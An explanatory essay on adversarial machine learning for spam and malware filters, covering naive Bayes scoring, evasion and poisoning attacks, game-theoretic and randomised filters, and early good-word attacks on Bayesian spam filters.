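# Spam and malware classifiers against attackers who adapt

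## Learned filters, the stationarity assumption and the security mindset

Spam and malware classifiers sort incoming emails and files into malicious and legitimate ones, so that a mail server or an antivirus product can block the malicious ones. Engineers at first wrote the sorting rules by hand, but such rules often miss new kinds of attack. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) describe in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* how this problem led researchers in the neighbouring field of network intrusion detection to turn to machine learning. They collected examples of normal and hostile traffic and had an algorithm work out the rule. Spam filtering also moved from hand-written rules to machine learning.

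Spammers change their messages when mail providers install such a learned filter, since they earn nothing from messages that nobody sees. Many other uses of machine learning do not have this difficulty; for example, people's handwriting does not change because a post office buys a machine to read addresses. An attacker who changes his behaviour in response to the classifier or defence in place is called an adaptive attacker. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) lists fraud detection, aerial surveillance and web search among the other fields with such attackers.

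### How a filter scores a message

The filter works on a list of numbers, called features, computed from each item. Mail filters usually have one feature per word, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 otherwise. For a program file, the features may record which system functions the file calls or how large its parts are. Researchers call the space of such lists the feature space, and the real emails, documents and programs the problem space. The difference matters to attackers because they can only send real items, which must still serve their purpose after being changed.

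Training starts from examples that somebody has already labelled as malicious or legitimate. The learning algorithm uses them to set the numbers in a formula that turns any list of features into a score. The filter blocks an item if its score exceeds a threshold.

Naive Bayes, the method that Dalvi and colleagues studied, is simple enough to derive in a few lines. Write x for a message and x₁, x₂ and so on for its features. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the message is spam:

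P(spam | x) = P(spam) × P(x | spam) / P(x)

The probability that it is legitimate has the same form, and dividing the one by the other removes P(x). The awkward part is P(x | spam), the chance that a spam message contains exactly this combination of words, because no collection of mail is large enough to count whole combinations. Naive Bayes gets round the problem by assuming that, within each class, words occur independently of one another. The chance of the combination is then the product of the chances of the single words. The assumption is false ("mortgage" and "rate" keep company), hence "naive", but it makes the counting easy. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

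log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

Naive Bayes over words computes the log odds that a message is spam by adding a constant for how common spam is overall to one term for each word. Training sets each term by counting how often the word occurs in the spam examples and in the legitimate ones. This makes naive Bayes a linear filter, which is a classifier that adds up one weight per feature and compares the sum with a threshold.

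Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the constant is zero, and the threshold is 2.0. If "cheap" occurs in 8% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, its weight is the natural logarithm of 4, about +1.4. If "mortgage" occurs in 5% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, its weight is the natural logarithm of 5, about +1.6. This example ignores the terms for absent words, which are close to zero when the words are rare. A message with both words scores 3.0, so the filter blocks it.

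Now the spammer adds two words that each occur in 1.1% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, so each has a weight of about -0.6. The first lowers the score to 2.4, and the filter still blocks the message. The second lowers it to 1.8, and the message passes.

The reader still sees the same cheap mortgage offer, but the added words have lowered the model's estimated odds of spam from about 20 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The model treats every word as a separate piece of evidence, so the sender can add words that make the message look legitimate. A word that lowers a message's spam score is called a good word, and changing a malicious message or file so that a trained classifier passes it is called an evasion attack.

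### Two kinds of error

A filter can make two kinds of error, and each needs its own measure. The detection rate is the share of malicious items that the filter catches; the rest are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it blocks. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error. If a mailbox receives 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, a filter with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5% leaves 50 spam messages in the inbox and blocks five legitimate ones.

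For most people, the five false positives are worse than the fifty false negatives. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, argue that this is because typical users read most or all of their inbox but rarely if ever open the spam folder. They can delete spam from the inbox with a glance and a click, but may never learn of a real message that was filtered out. Enough false positives, they argue, force users to switch the filter off or search the spam folder regularly, and either way they see more spam. The argument rests on common experience and doesn't quantify the harm of a lost message, but it fits how people use mail. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, add that users notice spam in the inbox and may correct the filter, but are less likely to notice a real message in the spam folder, so the more harmful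 error also produces less feedback.

Dalvi and colleagues build this preference into the threshold, which they derive from the values the defender attaches to each outcome. If correct verdicts carry no penalty, the rule is to block a message when the odds of spam exceed the penalty for a false positive divided by the penalty for a false negative. A threshold of 2.0 on the natural-log scale therefore fits a defender who considers blocking one legitimate message about 7.4 times as bad as letting one spam message through.

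A defender who must avoid false positives has to set a higher threshold, which helps the spammer because he only has to get his message's score below it. In the example, raising the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 reduces the number of words the spammer must add from four to two.

### What held-out accuracy promises

Developers usually test a learned filter by setting aside some of the labelled examples before training, then running the trained filter on them. The share it classifies correctly is the held-out accuracy. Using this figure to forecast the filter's performance assumes that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning that each possible message will turn up with the same probability. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this the stationarity assumption in *The security of machine learning*.

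Both training and testing rely on the stationarity assumption. During training, the algorithm looks for the formula that makes the fewest or least serious mistakes on the examples, usually with a penalty on complicated formulas so that it does not merely memorise them. A low error rate on the examples is useful only if future mail resembles them. During testing, the same resemblance makes the error rate on held-out mail an estimate of the future error rate, with a standard error that can be calculated. If a filter blocks 50 out of 10,000 randomly chosen held-out legitimate messages, its false positive rate is 0.5% with a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. Under stationarity, the rate will be roughly the same next month.

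This promise often holds well enough for data that nobody is manipulating, but it concerns only an average over messages that arrive as they did before. The filter may have any number of blind spots and still score high held-out accuracy, as long as ordinary mail rarely falls into them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the safety of advanced AI, illustrates the general point with numbers in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A system that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Someone trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe. An opponent who understands the system may find one on purpose, as in the mortgage example, where two words were enough. Yudkowsky attributes the difference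 to selection, meaning that some process is searching for the inputs that fail instead of sampling at random.

Testing on held-out data can also miss a fault unrelated to rare inputs. Barreno and colleagues cite a study by Mahoney and Chan of a well-known dataset of network traffic for testing intrusion detectors. The study found that accidental artefacts of how the data was produced could be used to distinguish hostile from normal traffic. A detector trained on such data can learn the artefacts instead of the attacks. The held-out data comes from the same dataset and contains the same artefacts, so the test doesn't reveal the fault. An attacker whose traffic lacks the artefacts may then go undetected.

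### Drift and adaptation

Mail changes even when nobody is trying to beat a filter, because people change jobs, shops announce sales and new products introduce new words. Change in the data over time, whatever its cause, is called drift, and the usual remedy is to retrain the filter. Nelson and colleagues assume an organisation that retrains its spam filter every week or so to keep up with changes in both legitimate mail and spam.

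A spammer's rewriting differs from ordinary drift because it responds to the filter. Dalvi and colleagues note that learning methods built for drift let the process that generates the data change over time, but "they do not allow this change to be a function of the classifier itself". The notation of Barreno and colleagues from 2010 makes the difference exact. Let f be the trained filter. Under stationarity, future mail has the same distribution as the training mail. Under ordinary drift, the two distributions differ, but the future one does not depend on f. Against an adaptive attacker, the future distribution is a function of f, or of whatever the attacker knows of f.

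If the defender had deployed a filter with quite different weights, the January sales would still have happened, but the spammer would have chosen different good words, because he picks them to suit the weights in use.

Dalvi and colleagues recount that early naive Bayes spam filters were at first quite successful. Spammers then learned to insert innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Engineers modified the filters to detect these tricks, and spammers moved on to new ones. A filter retrained each month on the previous month's mail can score well every time on held-out mail from that month and still miss the tricks spammers have adopted since. Dalvi and colleagues therefore modeled the contest as a game in which the filter anticipates the spammer's response.

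Retraining also gives attackers an opening, because a filter that learns from incoming mail learns partly from mail they wrote. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants training examples so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that a system that learns continuously copes better with long-term change but gives an adversary more chance to steer it, and that gradual steering may be hard to detect.

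Huang and colleagues describe a trade-off between resisting attackers and adapting to drift in a detector that encloses normal data in a sphere around their average and flags whatever falls outside. If the detector keeps all past data when it updates the average, the number of points an attacker must control grows exponentially with the distance he wants to move the sphere. But keeping all past data also makes the detector slower and slower to follow legitimate change.

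Huang and colleagues call violations of stationarity the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms. The formula for f supports this strong claim, since the training procedure has no term for an attacker who studies the resulting filter. The attacker is still limited in the problem space, however. Dalvi and colleagues observe that a spammer will not alter his message so much that it no longer helps to sell his product.

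### The security mindset

The security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could deliberately make a system fail. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. His example was a children's ant farm that came without ants. The buyer filled in a card with his address, and the company mailed him a tube of them. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any address that anyone wrote on the card.

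Some readers objected in the essay's comments that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as floods and lightning strikes, while security people study failures that someone causes deliberately. This distinction is close to the one between drift and adaptation, since only an attacker looks for the weakest point.

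If the attacker studies the filter's design, the defender has to decide how much of that design to assume the attacker knows. Cryptographers traditionally follow a principle from the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs that a defence should not depend on the attacker not knowing its design. Huang and colleagues apply this principle separately to each part of a learned filter.

- **The learning algorithm.** The designer should assume that the attacker knows it. For SpamBayes, the open-source spam filter that they attacked in their own experiments, anyone could download the code.
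- **The features.** A designer may hope to keep specialised features secret, but many are standard (single words, for instance), and an attacker can often approximate the others.
- **The training data.** Secrecy is more plausible here, because mail providers guard their users' mail for other reasons. Even so, the spammer has contributed some of the data himself and has a fair idea of how often people use common words.

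The analogy with cryptography is imperfect because a spam filter has no secret key that its owner can replace at once if it leaks. The filter's weights come from mail, much of which spammers wrote. An attacker who knew the algorithm, the features and all the data could rebuild the exact classifier and compute the best attack against it, but Huang and colleagues warn that assuming this much knowledge in every case would be too pessimistic. The solution is to write a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and costs, and to judge the filter against it. In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker when in doubt.

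An attacker's access to a filter depends partly on how the defender deploys it. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues compared an intrusion detector that each site trains for itself with one that all customers share. The shared detector learns of new intrusions sooner, but any attacker who obtains a copy can query it by sending test items to see how it responds. The site-trained detector doesn't give attackers this access, but it has less data to learn from.

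Yudkowsky's dialogue divides the security mindset into two parts. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder part is finding the assumptions behind the belief that a system is safe, and redesigning the system so that it no longer needs them. His example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone might read the file, so he hides it, then encrypts it and hides the key, then encrypts the key. The extra layers add less protection than they seem to, because an intruder who finds an unforeseen way to read the disk may well reach all the hiding places the same way. The better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that can be used to check the password but not to recover it, so the system no longer depends on nobody reading the file.

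Yudkowsky says the distinction is his own. One of his two characters objects that it looks like a difference of degree, and the other concedes that real categories are fuzzy but keeps the distinction anyway. It is useful for thinking about filters. A rule against stray punctuation, added after spammers start using it, blocks one known attack. A more thorough designer would notice that the filter assumes the sender's choice of words is honest evidence of his purpose, and would look for evidence the sender does not control. Huang and colleagues point out that a sender completely controls an email's content but cannot fully determine its route or arrival time, and has no control over the information that relaying servers add.

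The designer of a learned filter can follow this advice only so far, however. With passwords, the designer could remove the dangerous assumption altogether. Huang and colleagues note that every learning algorithm has to assume something about its data to generalise at all, and that methods with weaker assumptions tend to need more data. Any filter that learns from the past therefore relies on some form of the stationarity assumption. The designer can still choose which regularities have to persist and how hard it would be for an attacker to break them.

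### A classification of attacks

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed classifying attacks on learning systems along three axes, and in 2010 they applied the scheme to spam.

*Influence* concerns whether the attacker can affect the training data. If he can, the attack is causative, as in poisoning. A spammer who plans a campaign might first send harmless messages that contain the same words in a different order. A filter that counts single words cannot tell the two apart, and if it trains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it may let the campaign through. Timing is a serious obstacle, since the filter must retrain on the decoys before the real messages go out. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes that the trained filter already makes, as the two added words do in the mortgage example.

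*Violation* is the type of error the attacker wants to cause. An integrity attack aims to cause false negatives, such as spam reaching the inbox, while an availability attack aims to cause false positives or, more generally, to make the system useless. As an example of an availability attack, Nelson and colleagues describe a company that wants a rival's bid to go to the customer's spam folder. Huang and colleagues later added the privacy attack, in which the attacker uses the filter's answers to infer confidential facts about its training data.

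*Specificity* is how particular the attacker is about what gets through the filter. A spammer who needs the filter to miss one finished advertisement is making a targeted attack. A spammer who has many variants and is content if any of them gets through is making an indiscriminate attack, which is easier, though the number of attempts may give him away. Barreno and colleagues treat specificity as a continuum.

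Two choices on each axis give eight classes, and real attacks are spread unevenly among them. Huang and colleagues write that spammers' known attacks on deployed filters tend to be exploratory integrity attacks (evasion). Exploratory availability attacks on the learning component are uncommon, and Barreno and colleagues suspect that an attacker who wants to cause disruption without touching the training data has better ways to do it. For example, the attacker can send spam with the victim's address in the sender field, so that bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox.

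Influence also determines the order in which the attacker and defender act. In an exploratory attack, the defender trains on clean data and the attacker responds, while in a causative attack, the attacker can act before the filter exists. Violation and specificity determine which errors harm the defender most. The three axes don't cover how much the attacker knows or what he loses by changing his attack, so the same class can include both hopeless and easy attacks. For a spammer who adds good words, success depends on how well he can guess the filter's weights, how many queries he can send, and how many words he can add to his advertisement before people stop buying.

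## The 2004 spam game: a filter that anticipates the spammer

To anticipate a spammer, a filter's designer needs some idea of what the spammer gains from a delivered message and loses by changing it. Dalvi and colleagues assigned numbers to both in their game. They worked out the spammer's best attack on an ordinary naive Bayes filter, then built a second filter that accounts for this attack.

### Payoffs and moves

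The filter's payoff depends on its verdict and on whether the message is spam. In the experiments, it gained 1 for each correct verdict and lost 1 for each spam message it let through. For each legitimate message it blocked, it lost 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run. The model can also subtract from the payoff when the filter measures a feature. This matters in a field like counter-terrorism, where measurements can require many staff and expensive equipment, but reading the words of an email takes almost no resources.

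The spammer earns 20 points when a spam message gets through and none when the filter blocks it. He loses points for each feature he changes, and these deductions add up to represent whatever he loses by rewriting his advertisement. He cannot alter other people's legitimate mail.

The game starts with a naive Bayes filter trained on untampered mail. The spammer, who knows the filter's weights, changes his messages to get past it. The defender then switches to the best rule against those changes, and the main version of the game ends there.

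Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium instead, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only his own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists if every change to a message either lowers the spammer's payoff by one unit or is impossible. In general, though, finding one is infeasible because there are too many possible filters. With n yes-or-no features there are 2^n possible messages, and a filter may block any subset of them, so ten words already allow about 10^308 different filters. Using an equilibrium strategy also means assuming that the opponent plays perfectly, and the theory offers no guidance for when he doesn't.

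### The cheapest disguise

Call the amount by which a blocked message exceeds the threshold its gap. Each change the spammer could make has a price and lowers the score by some amount, its gain. He wants the cheapest set of changes whose gains add up to at least the gap. Dalvi and colleagues call the resulting message the minimum cost camouflage and write the search for it as an integer program. Let δ(i, v) be 1 if the spammer changes feature i to the value v, and 0 if he does not:

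minimise Σ price(i, v) × δ(i, v)

subject to Σ gain(i, v) × δ(i, v) ≥ gap, with at most one new value for each feature

This is a form of the knapsack problem, and no known method solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues get round the difficulty by rounding the scores to whole steps and building up the answer one feature at a time, a technique known as dynamic programming. Let F(i, w) be the lowest price of reducing the score by at least w steps using only the first i features. Then

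F(i, w) = the minimum over v of [price(i, v) + F(i − 1, w − gain(i, v))]

The spammer can also leave a feature unchanged, which adds nothing to F or to the reduction. F is zero when no reduction is needed, and infinite when some is needed but no features remain. Smaller steps make the answer more accurate but the calculation longer.

The mortgage message from the previous section scores 3.0 against a threshold of 2.0, so its gap is 1.0, or five steps of 0.2. Suppose the spammer can add three words that are common on a linguistics mailing list, and each added letter counts as one unit. "Noun" lowers the score by three steps for 4 units, "syntax" by two steps for 6, and "phoneme" by five steps for 7. The table gives the fewest units needed for each reduction as more words become available.

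| Words available | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noun | 4 | 4 | 4 | impossible | impossible |
| noun, syntax | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| noun, syntax, phoneme | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

The shortest disguise is the single word "phoneme", which has 7 letters. A spammer who started with the word that gives the largest reduction per letter would pick "noun" and then also need "syntax", for a total of 10 letters.

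The spammer disguises a message only if getting it delivered is worth more to him than he spends on the disguise. If delivery is worth 10, he adds "phoneme" and comes out 3 ahead. If it is worth only 6, adding the word would put him 1 behind, so he leaves the mail alone and the filter blocks it. Dalvi and colleagues found a shortcut that can identify such cases without filling in the table. The best word here lowers the score by 0.15 per unit spent, so spending 6 units can lower it by at most 0.9, which is less than the gap.

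### How the filter replies

The spammer's changes affect only one of the quantities that the filter uses, the probability of seeing a given message among spam. Legitimate mail stays as it was, and so does the overall share of spam. Write A(x) for the message that the spammer sends when he starts from x. When a message x′ arrives, the new filter computes

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every original x for which A(x) = x′

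The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unaltered, either because naive Bayes classifies it as legitimate or because disguising it would not be worthwhile.

Suppose delivery is worth 10 to the spammer, and "phoneme" occurs in 0.74% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. A message arrives with "cheap", "mortgage" and "phoneme". Naive Bayes puts the odds of spam at about 7.4 to 1, just low enough for the message to pass. The adversary-aware filter also considers that the spammer may have added "phoneme" to a message that lacked it. In spam, that original is about 134 times as common as a version that contains the word by chance. Adding the two possibilities raises the odds to about 1,000 to 1, so "phoneme" is now strong evidence of disguise and the filter blocks the message.

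A long message could have a vast number of possible originals. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the easiest disguise for some original, it is also the easiest disguise for every message partway between the two. The filter can therefore look for originals by undoing one change at a time. Summing only over originals that differ from x′ by one change underestimates the true total, but it worked well in the experiments and took less than five milliseconds per email on average.

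Under this formula, the aware filter gives the undisguised mortgage message a spam probability of zero and lets it through, because the spammer would have disguised it. Dalvi and colleagues mention that this effect lets through some legitimate messages that naive Bayes blocks. But a spammer who never disguises his messages also gets them delivered.

### Results on Ling-Spam

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. Dalvi and colleagues simulated three kinds of spammer:

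- **Added words.** The spammer may add any word at a price of 1, which gives him a budget of 20 words. Since all words cost the same, he simply adds the best ones first.
- **Added length.** Each added character costs 0.1, so he can afford 200 characters and prefers short words.
- **Synonyms.** He may replace a word with a synonym from the WordNet dictionary at a price of 1, which keeps the meaning of his advertisement.

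The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed, for the three penalties on blocking a legitimate message.

| Spam | Filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Naive Bayes | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Added words | Naive Bayes | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Added words | Aware | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Added length | Naive Bayes | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Added length | Aware | 94 | 124 | 165 |
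| Synonyms | Naive Bayes | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| Synonyms | Aware | 164 | 196 | 229 |

With a penalty of 10, naive Bayes detected about 80% of untouched spam but none after the spammer added words. The aware filter brought detection back to 81%. It blocked only one legitimate message across all runs, with synonyms at the lowest penalty, while naive Bayes blocked one or two in every run. Replacing words with synonyms hurt naive Bayes less than adding words did, but the aware filter recovered less of the loss. A plausible reason is that synonyms look less out of place in an advertisement than added linguistics terms do.

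On a second collection, whose legitimate mail was about conferences and jobs, the attack pushed the average payoff of naive Bayes below zero. Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on the second collection to simulate ordinary drift. The results were only slightly worse than when the filters were trained on the second collection.

The test favored the aware filter because the simulated spammer matched the filter's assumptions exactly, with the same prices and the same payoff for delivery. The fall from 481 misses to 93 therefore shows the benefit of a correct forecast, but not how often a forecast about real spammers would be correct. Ling-Spam also makes the spammer's task look easier than it would be in a mixed mailbox, because its legitimate mail comes from a single mailing list and shares a distinctive vocabulary.

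### Why the repeated game oscillates

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds on Ling-Spam, allowing the spammer only to add words. After each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the filter's latest classifications and attacked that model. The filter based its next response on the same model. The aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its average payoff alternated between two values instead of settling.

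This happens because each model learns only from the latest round of mail. Suppose "phoneme" is a good word in one round, so the spammer adds it to his messages. The next model learns from mail in which "phoneme" appears in a great deal of spam, and it no longer treats the word as a sign of legitimate mail. The spammer switches to other words, and "phoneme" disappears from spam. The following model then treats it as a good word again, and the spammer goes back to using it.

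### What the spammer knows and believes

The game assumes complete information: each side knows the other's payoffs and costs, and the spammer also knows the filter's weights. This lets the filter work out exactly which original messages lead to which disguised ones. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that complete information is unlikely in practice, though they thought each side could make a rough guess. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek objected a year later that a spammer has to learn about the filter before he can attack it.

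The filter designer's own uncertainty about the spammer is easier to handle. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, by Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, keeps the sum over original messages but multiplies each term by the probability that the spammer would turn that original into the message received. Under complete information, these probabilities are all 0 or 1. Otherwise, the designer estimates them by drawing many possible spammers at random, each with his own payoffs and beliefs, computing the best attack for each, and counting how often each disguise comes up.

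In the mortgage example, suppose that half of the imagined spammers find the disguise worthwhile. The disguised message still has odds of about 500 to 1, so the filter blocks it. The undisguised message has half its original odds of 20 to 1, and the resulting 10 to 1 is also above the threshold of 7.4 to 1. Allowing for doubt about the spammer thus lets the filter block the lazy spammer's mail, which previously got through. However, the designer has to choose a range of plausible spammers, and a poor choice would give poor probabilities.

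The other doubtful assumption is that the spammer thinks he faces plain naive Bayes. This keeps the calculation finite, because otherwise the filter would have to anticipate a spammer who anticipates the filter, and so on. It also means that the filter he tries to evade is linear, which the dynamic programme requires. But a spammer who tests his messages on the filter in use will soon notice that disguised ones are still caught. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio make a similar criticism in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, objecting that each player in the 2004 game adapts only once.

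### Filters that commit first

A designer can instead assume that the spammer sees the finished filter and responds as well as he can. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other reacts. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) applied it to spam in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. They choose the filter's weights to minimise its loss on the mail that the spammer would send in reply to those weights. This puts one optimisation problem inside another, and such bilevel problems are hard to solve even when every formula in them is linear.

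Brückner and Scheffer made their game tractable by penalizing the sender by half the squared distance that he moves a message in feature space. His best reply is to move it directly against the filter's weights, which lowers the score fastest. If he also values every reduction in score equally, all scores fall by the same amount. Training the filter with a wider safety margin for spam than for legitimate mail can prepare it for this shift, and an existing learning method, the support vector machine with uneven margins, does that.

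Their model avoids two other assumptions that researchers often make about the attacker:

- **The attacker wants to do as much harm as possible.** This gives the filter a guarantee against the worst case. But a fraudster wants profit, and his profit is not simply the mail provider's loss, so a filter built for the worst case may be needlessly cautious.
- **Both sides choose at the same moment.** Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, identified conditions under which such a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Playing it is the best course only if the spammer plays it too and knows nothing of the filter beforehand. If he deviates, both sides may do arbitrarily badly.

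In 2011 they compared seven methods on four collections of real email. They trained each filter on 400 messages drawn from the oldest 4,000 and tested it on later mail in chronological order. Counting only statistically significant differences, the best commit-first filter beat an ordinary support vector machine 69 times and lost 6 times. It beat the worst-case version 48 times and lost 9. Against the filter from the simultaneous game it won 16 times and lost 14, so the order of moves made little difference here. The advantage over ordinary methods shrank with more training data and was slight on a collection that covered only a few months.

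Testing on later mail is a better check than testing on a simulated spammer who behaves as the model assumes, but the senders of that mail had never seen these seven filters. The test shows that the commit-first filter handles changes that were happening anyway well, including spammers' reactions to other filters, but not how it would perform once spammers reacted to it. Successors to *Stackelberg Games* include *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), which assumes that an attacker with several equally good replies picks the one that hurts the filter most.

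The squared-distance shortcut works only if the spammer can move a message by any amount in any direction. Real messages either contain a word or don't. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, therefore built a commit-first game for yes-or-no features. Each spam message in the training data stands for a separate spammer, who would like to send exactly that message and will tolerate only a limited amount of change. Their exact solution handles only dozens of features, so they added a simpler method that handles thousands:

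1. Train a filter on the labelled mail.
2. Compute each spammer's best evasion of that filter.
3. Add the evasions to the training data as spam and train again.
4. Stop when the spammers have no new evasions.

Training a classifier on items modified by a simulated attacker is called adversarial training, and by 2026 researchers were training malware detectors with bilevel methods. When Li and Vorobeychik's version stops, the training data already contains each spammer's best reply to the final filter. This guarantees that the filter's loss on that data is at least as large as its loss against those replies, so reducing the first lowers the upper limit on the second. In their experiments, the procedure usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

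It also cannot cycle as the 2004 game did, because it keeps the evasions from all earlier rounds. Once "phoneme" has appeared in spam, for example, it stays in the training data.

The guarantee holds only if the simulated spammers find evasions as good as those of real ones, and finding the best evasion is a hard problem. It also depends on how difficult the model assumes each change is for the spammer. Li and Vorobeychik point out that the usual measure, which counts changed features, doesn't account for easy substitutions such as synonyms. When they let simulated attackers swap similar words freely, the error rates of four standard classifiers rose sharply, and they rose further as the groups of interchangeable words grew. The retraining method still performed fairly well when the attacker's behaviour differed from the assumed model, at least for the mismatches they tried.

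### Randomised filters and equilibria

A filter that always applies the same rule gives the spammer a fixed target. The defender could instead train two filters and choose between them at random for each message. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied how much this helps. They first proved that an attacker who sees enough of a single filter's decisions can reconstruct it, provided the defender was able to learn it efficiently. This works because the decisions serve as labelled examples, and the defender has already shown that rules of this kind can be learned from examples.

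If the defender switches randomly between two filters, the attacker's best reconstruction still makes errors. When the filters disagree on a share Δ of all mail and the defender uses one of them with probability p, the attacker's error rate is Δ × min(p, 1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. For example, suppose two filters have error rates of 2% and 3% and disagree on 4% of mail. Using each half the time raises the defender's error rate from 2% to 2.5% and gives the attacker's reconstruction an error rate of 2%.

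Vorobeychik and Li found that the defender should almost always either mix the two filters evenly or use only the better one, although intuition suggests a mix that favours the better one. As p, the probability of using the worse filter, rises from zero to one half, the attacker's error and the defender's error both grow linearly. Even mixing is therefore best throughout that range if the attacker's error matters more to the defender, and using only the better filter is best if his own error matters more. In their models of actual attacks, even mixing was best against targeted attacks, while using only the better filter was usually best against indiscriminate ones.

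Randomising helps only as far as the two filters disagree. In experiments on Enron email, it hindered reconstruction when the filters had little training data. The benefit faded with more data because the filters became more alike, as good filters tend to.

Dritsoula and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion by letting the defender choose among all possible classifiers, in a game where both sides move at once. At equilibrium the defender must randomise, but needs only simple rules that block anything whose value to the attacker exceeds some threshold. The attacker imitates the pattern of normal behaviour, but only among the options that benefit him most.

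The chance of detection has to rise with the attacker's reward. If one attack is worth 1 more to him than another and being caught reduces his payoff by 10, the defender must catch the more rewarding attack 10 percentage points more often, or the attacker will always choose it.

The model assumes that the attacker keeps his reward even when he is caught. This suits a malicious app that earns money before the store removes it, but not spam blocked before anyone reads it. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) extends the approach to several types of attacker and a defender who doesn't know which one he faces. The defender's equilibrium strategy in that model also minimises his worst-case loss, as does his strategy if he has to commit first.

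In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton asked whether the contest ever stops oscillating. In their game the attacker moves first and the filter responds. Brückner and Scheffer object that the attacker then discloses his changes before the filter has to choose, which removes most of the difficulty. But the assumption lets designers estimate where the contest would settle, and so judge whether a set of features is worth using before they spend years on small adjustments.

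Kantarcioglu and colleagues tried this on artificial data with six features. When changes cost the attacker nothing, adapting raised his expected profit per item from 0.19 to 0.50. When each change reduced his profit even moderately, adapting raised it only to 0.20, so he had little reason to change anything. They conclude that a defender should favour features that are expensive to alter. Their example is from 2005, when checking senders' network addresses and blocking mail sent directly from home computers reduced the share of spam, while people still debated whether filtering by content worked.

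## Good-word attacks on spam filters, with and without test queries

In a good-word attack, a spammer adds words that the filter associates with legitimate mail to his advertisement and leaves the rest unchanged. The spammer in the 2004 game knew the filter's weights, but a real spammer has to guess which words will work or find out by experiment. The programmer Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian spam filters, thought spammers could get past them only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. In *So Far, So Good* (2003), he reported that spammers were trying both and that his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

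Graham argued in 2002 that spammers would find it hard to identify good words. To outweigh the words that suggest spam, a spammer needs words that are unusually common in the recipient's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends or terms from work. These differ from person to person, and Graham thought spammers had no way to discover them.

### The first tests

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks that John Graham-Cumming, of the open-source filter project POPFile, tried on his own filter and presented at a conference at MIT in January 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the modified messages got through. In the second, he also included a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when someone opens the message. By recording which random words were in the delivered messages, he found a small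 set that could get spam through, but he had to send 10,000 messages to a single user to find it. A mail program that doesn't load remote images cuts off this feedback.

Skip Montanaro, a Python programmer, suggested that Graham-Cumming could have done without the 10,000 messages by taking words from web pages and public postings that mention his email address. Graham-Cumming replied in *spam classification breaker* (2004) that he had tried this too. It worked less well than feedback, but his filter treated about 40% of the uncommon words he found near his address as pure signs of legitimate mail. Graham's argument therefore fails for people who write a lot in public.

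Later in 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, compared the effects of adding random dictionary words and common English words to spam. They took one short spam message, made 1,000 variants of it for each number of added words, and ran them through two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. CRM114 caught every variant. SpamBayes can label a message "unsure" as well as spam or legitimate. With 100 dictionary words added, it labeled 978 of the 1,000 variants unsure and passed none as legitimate, but with 100 common words it passed 943. When SpamBayes was first trained on the original message, it still passed 735 of the variants with 100 common words.

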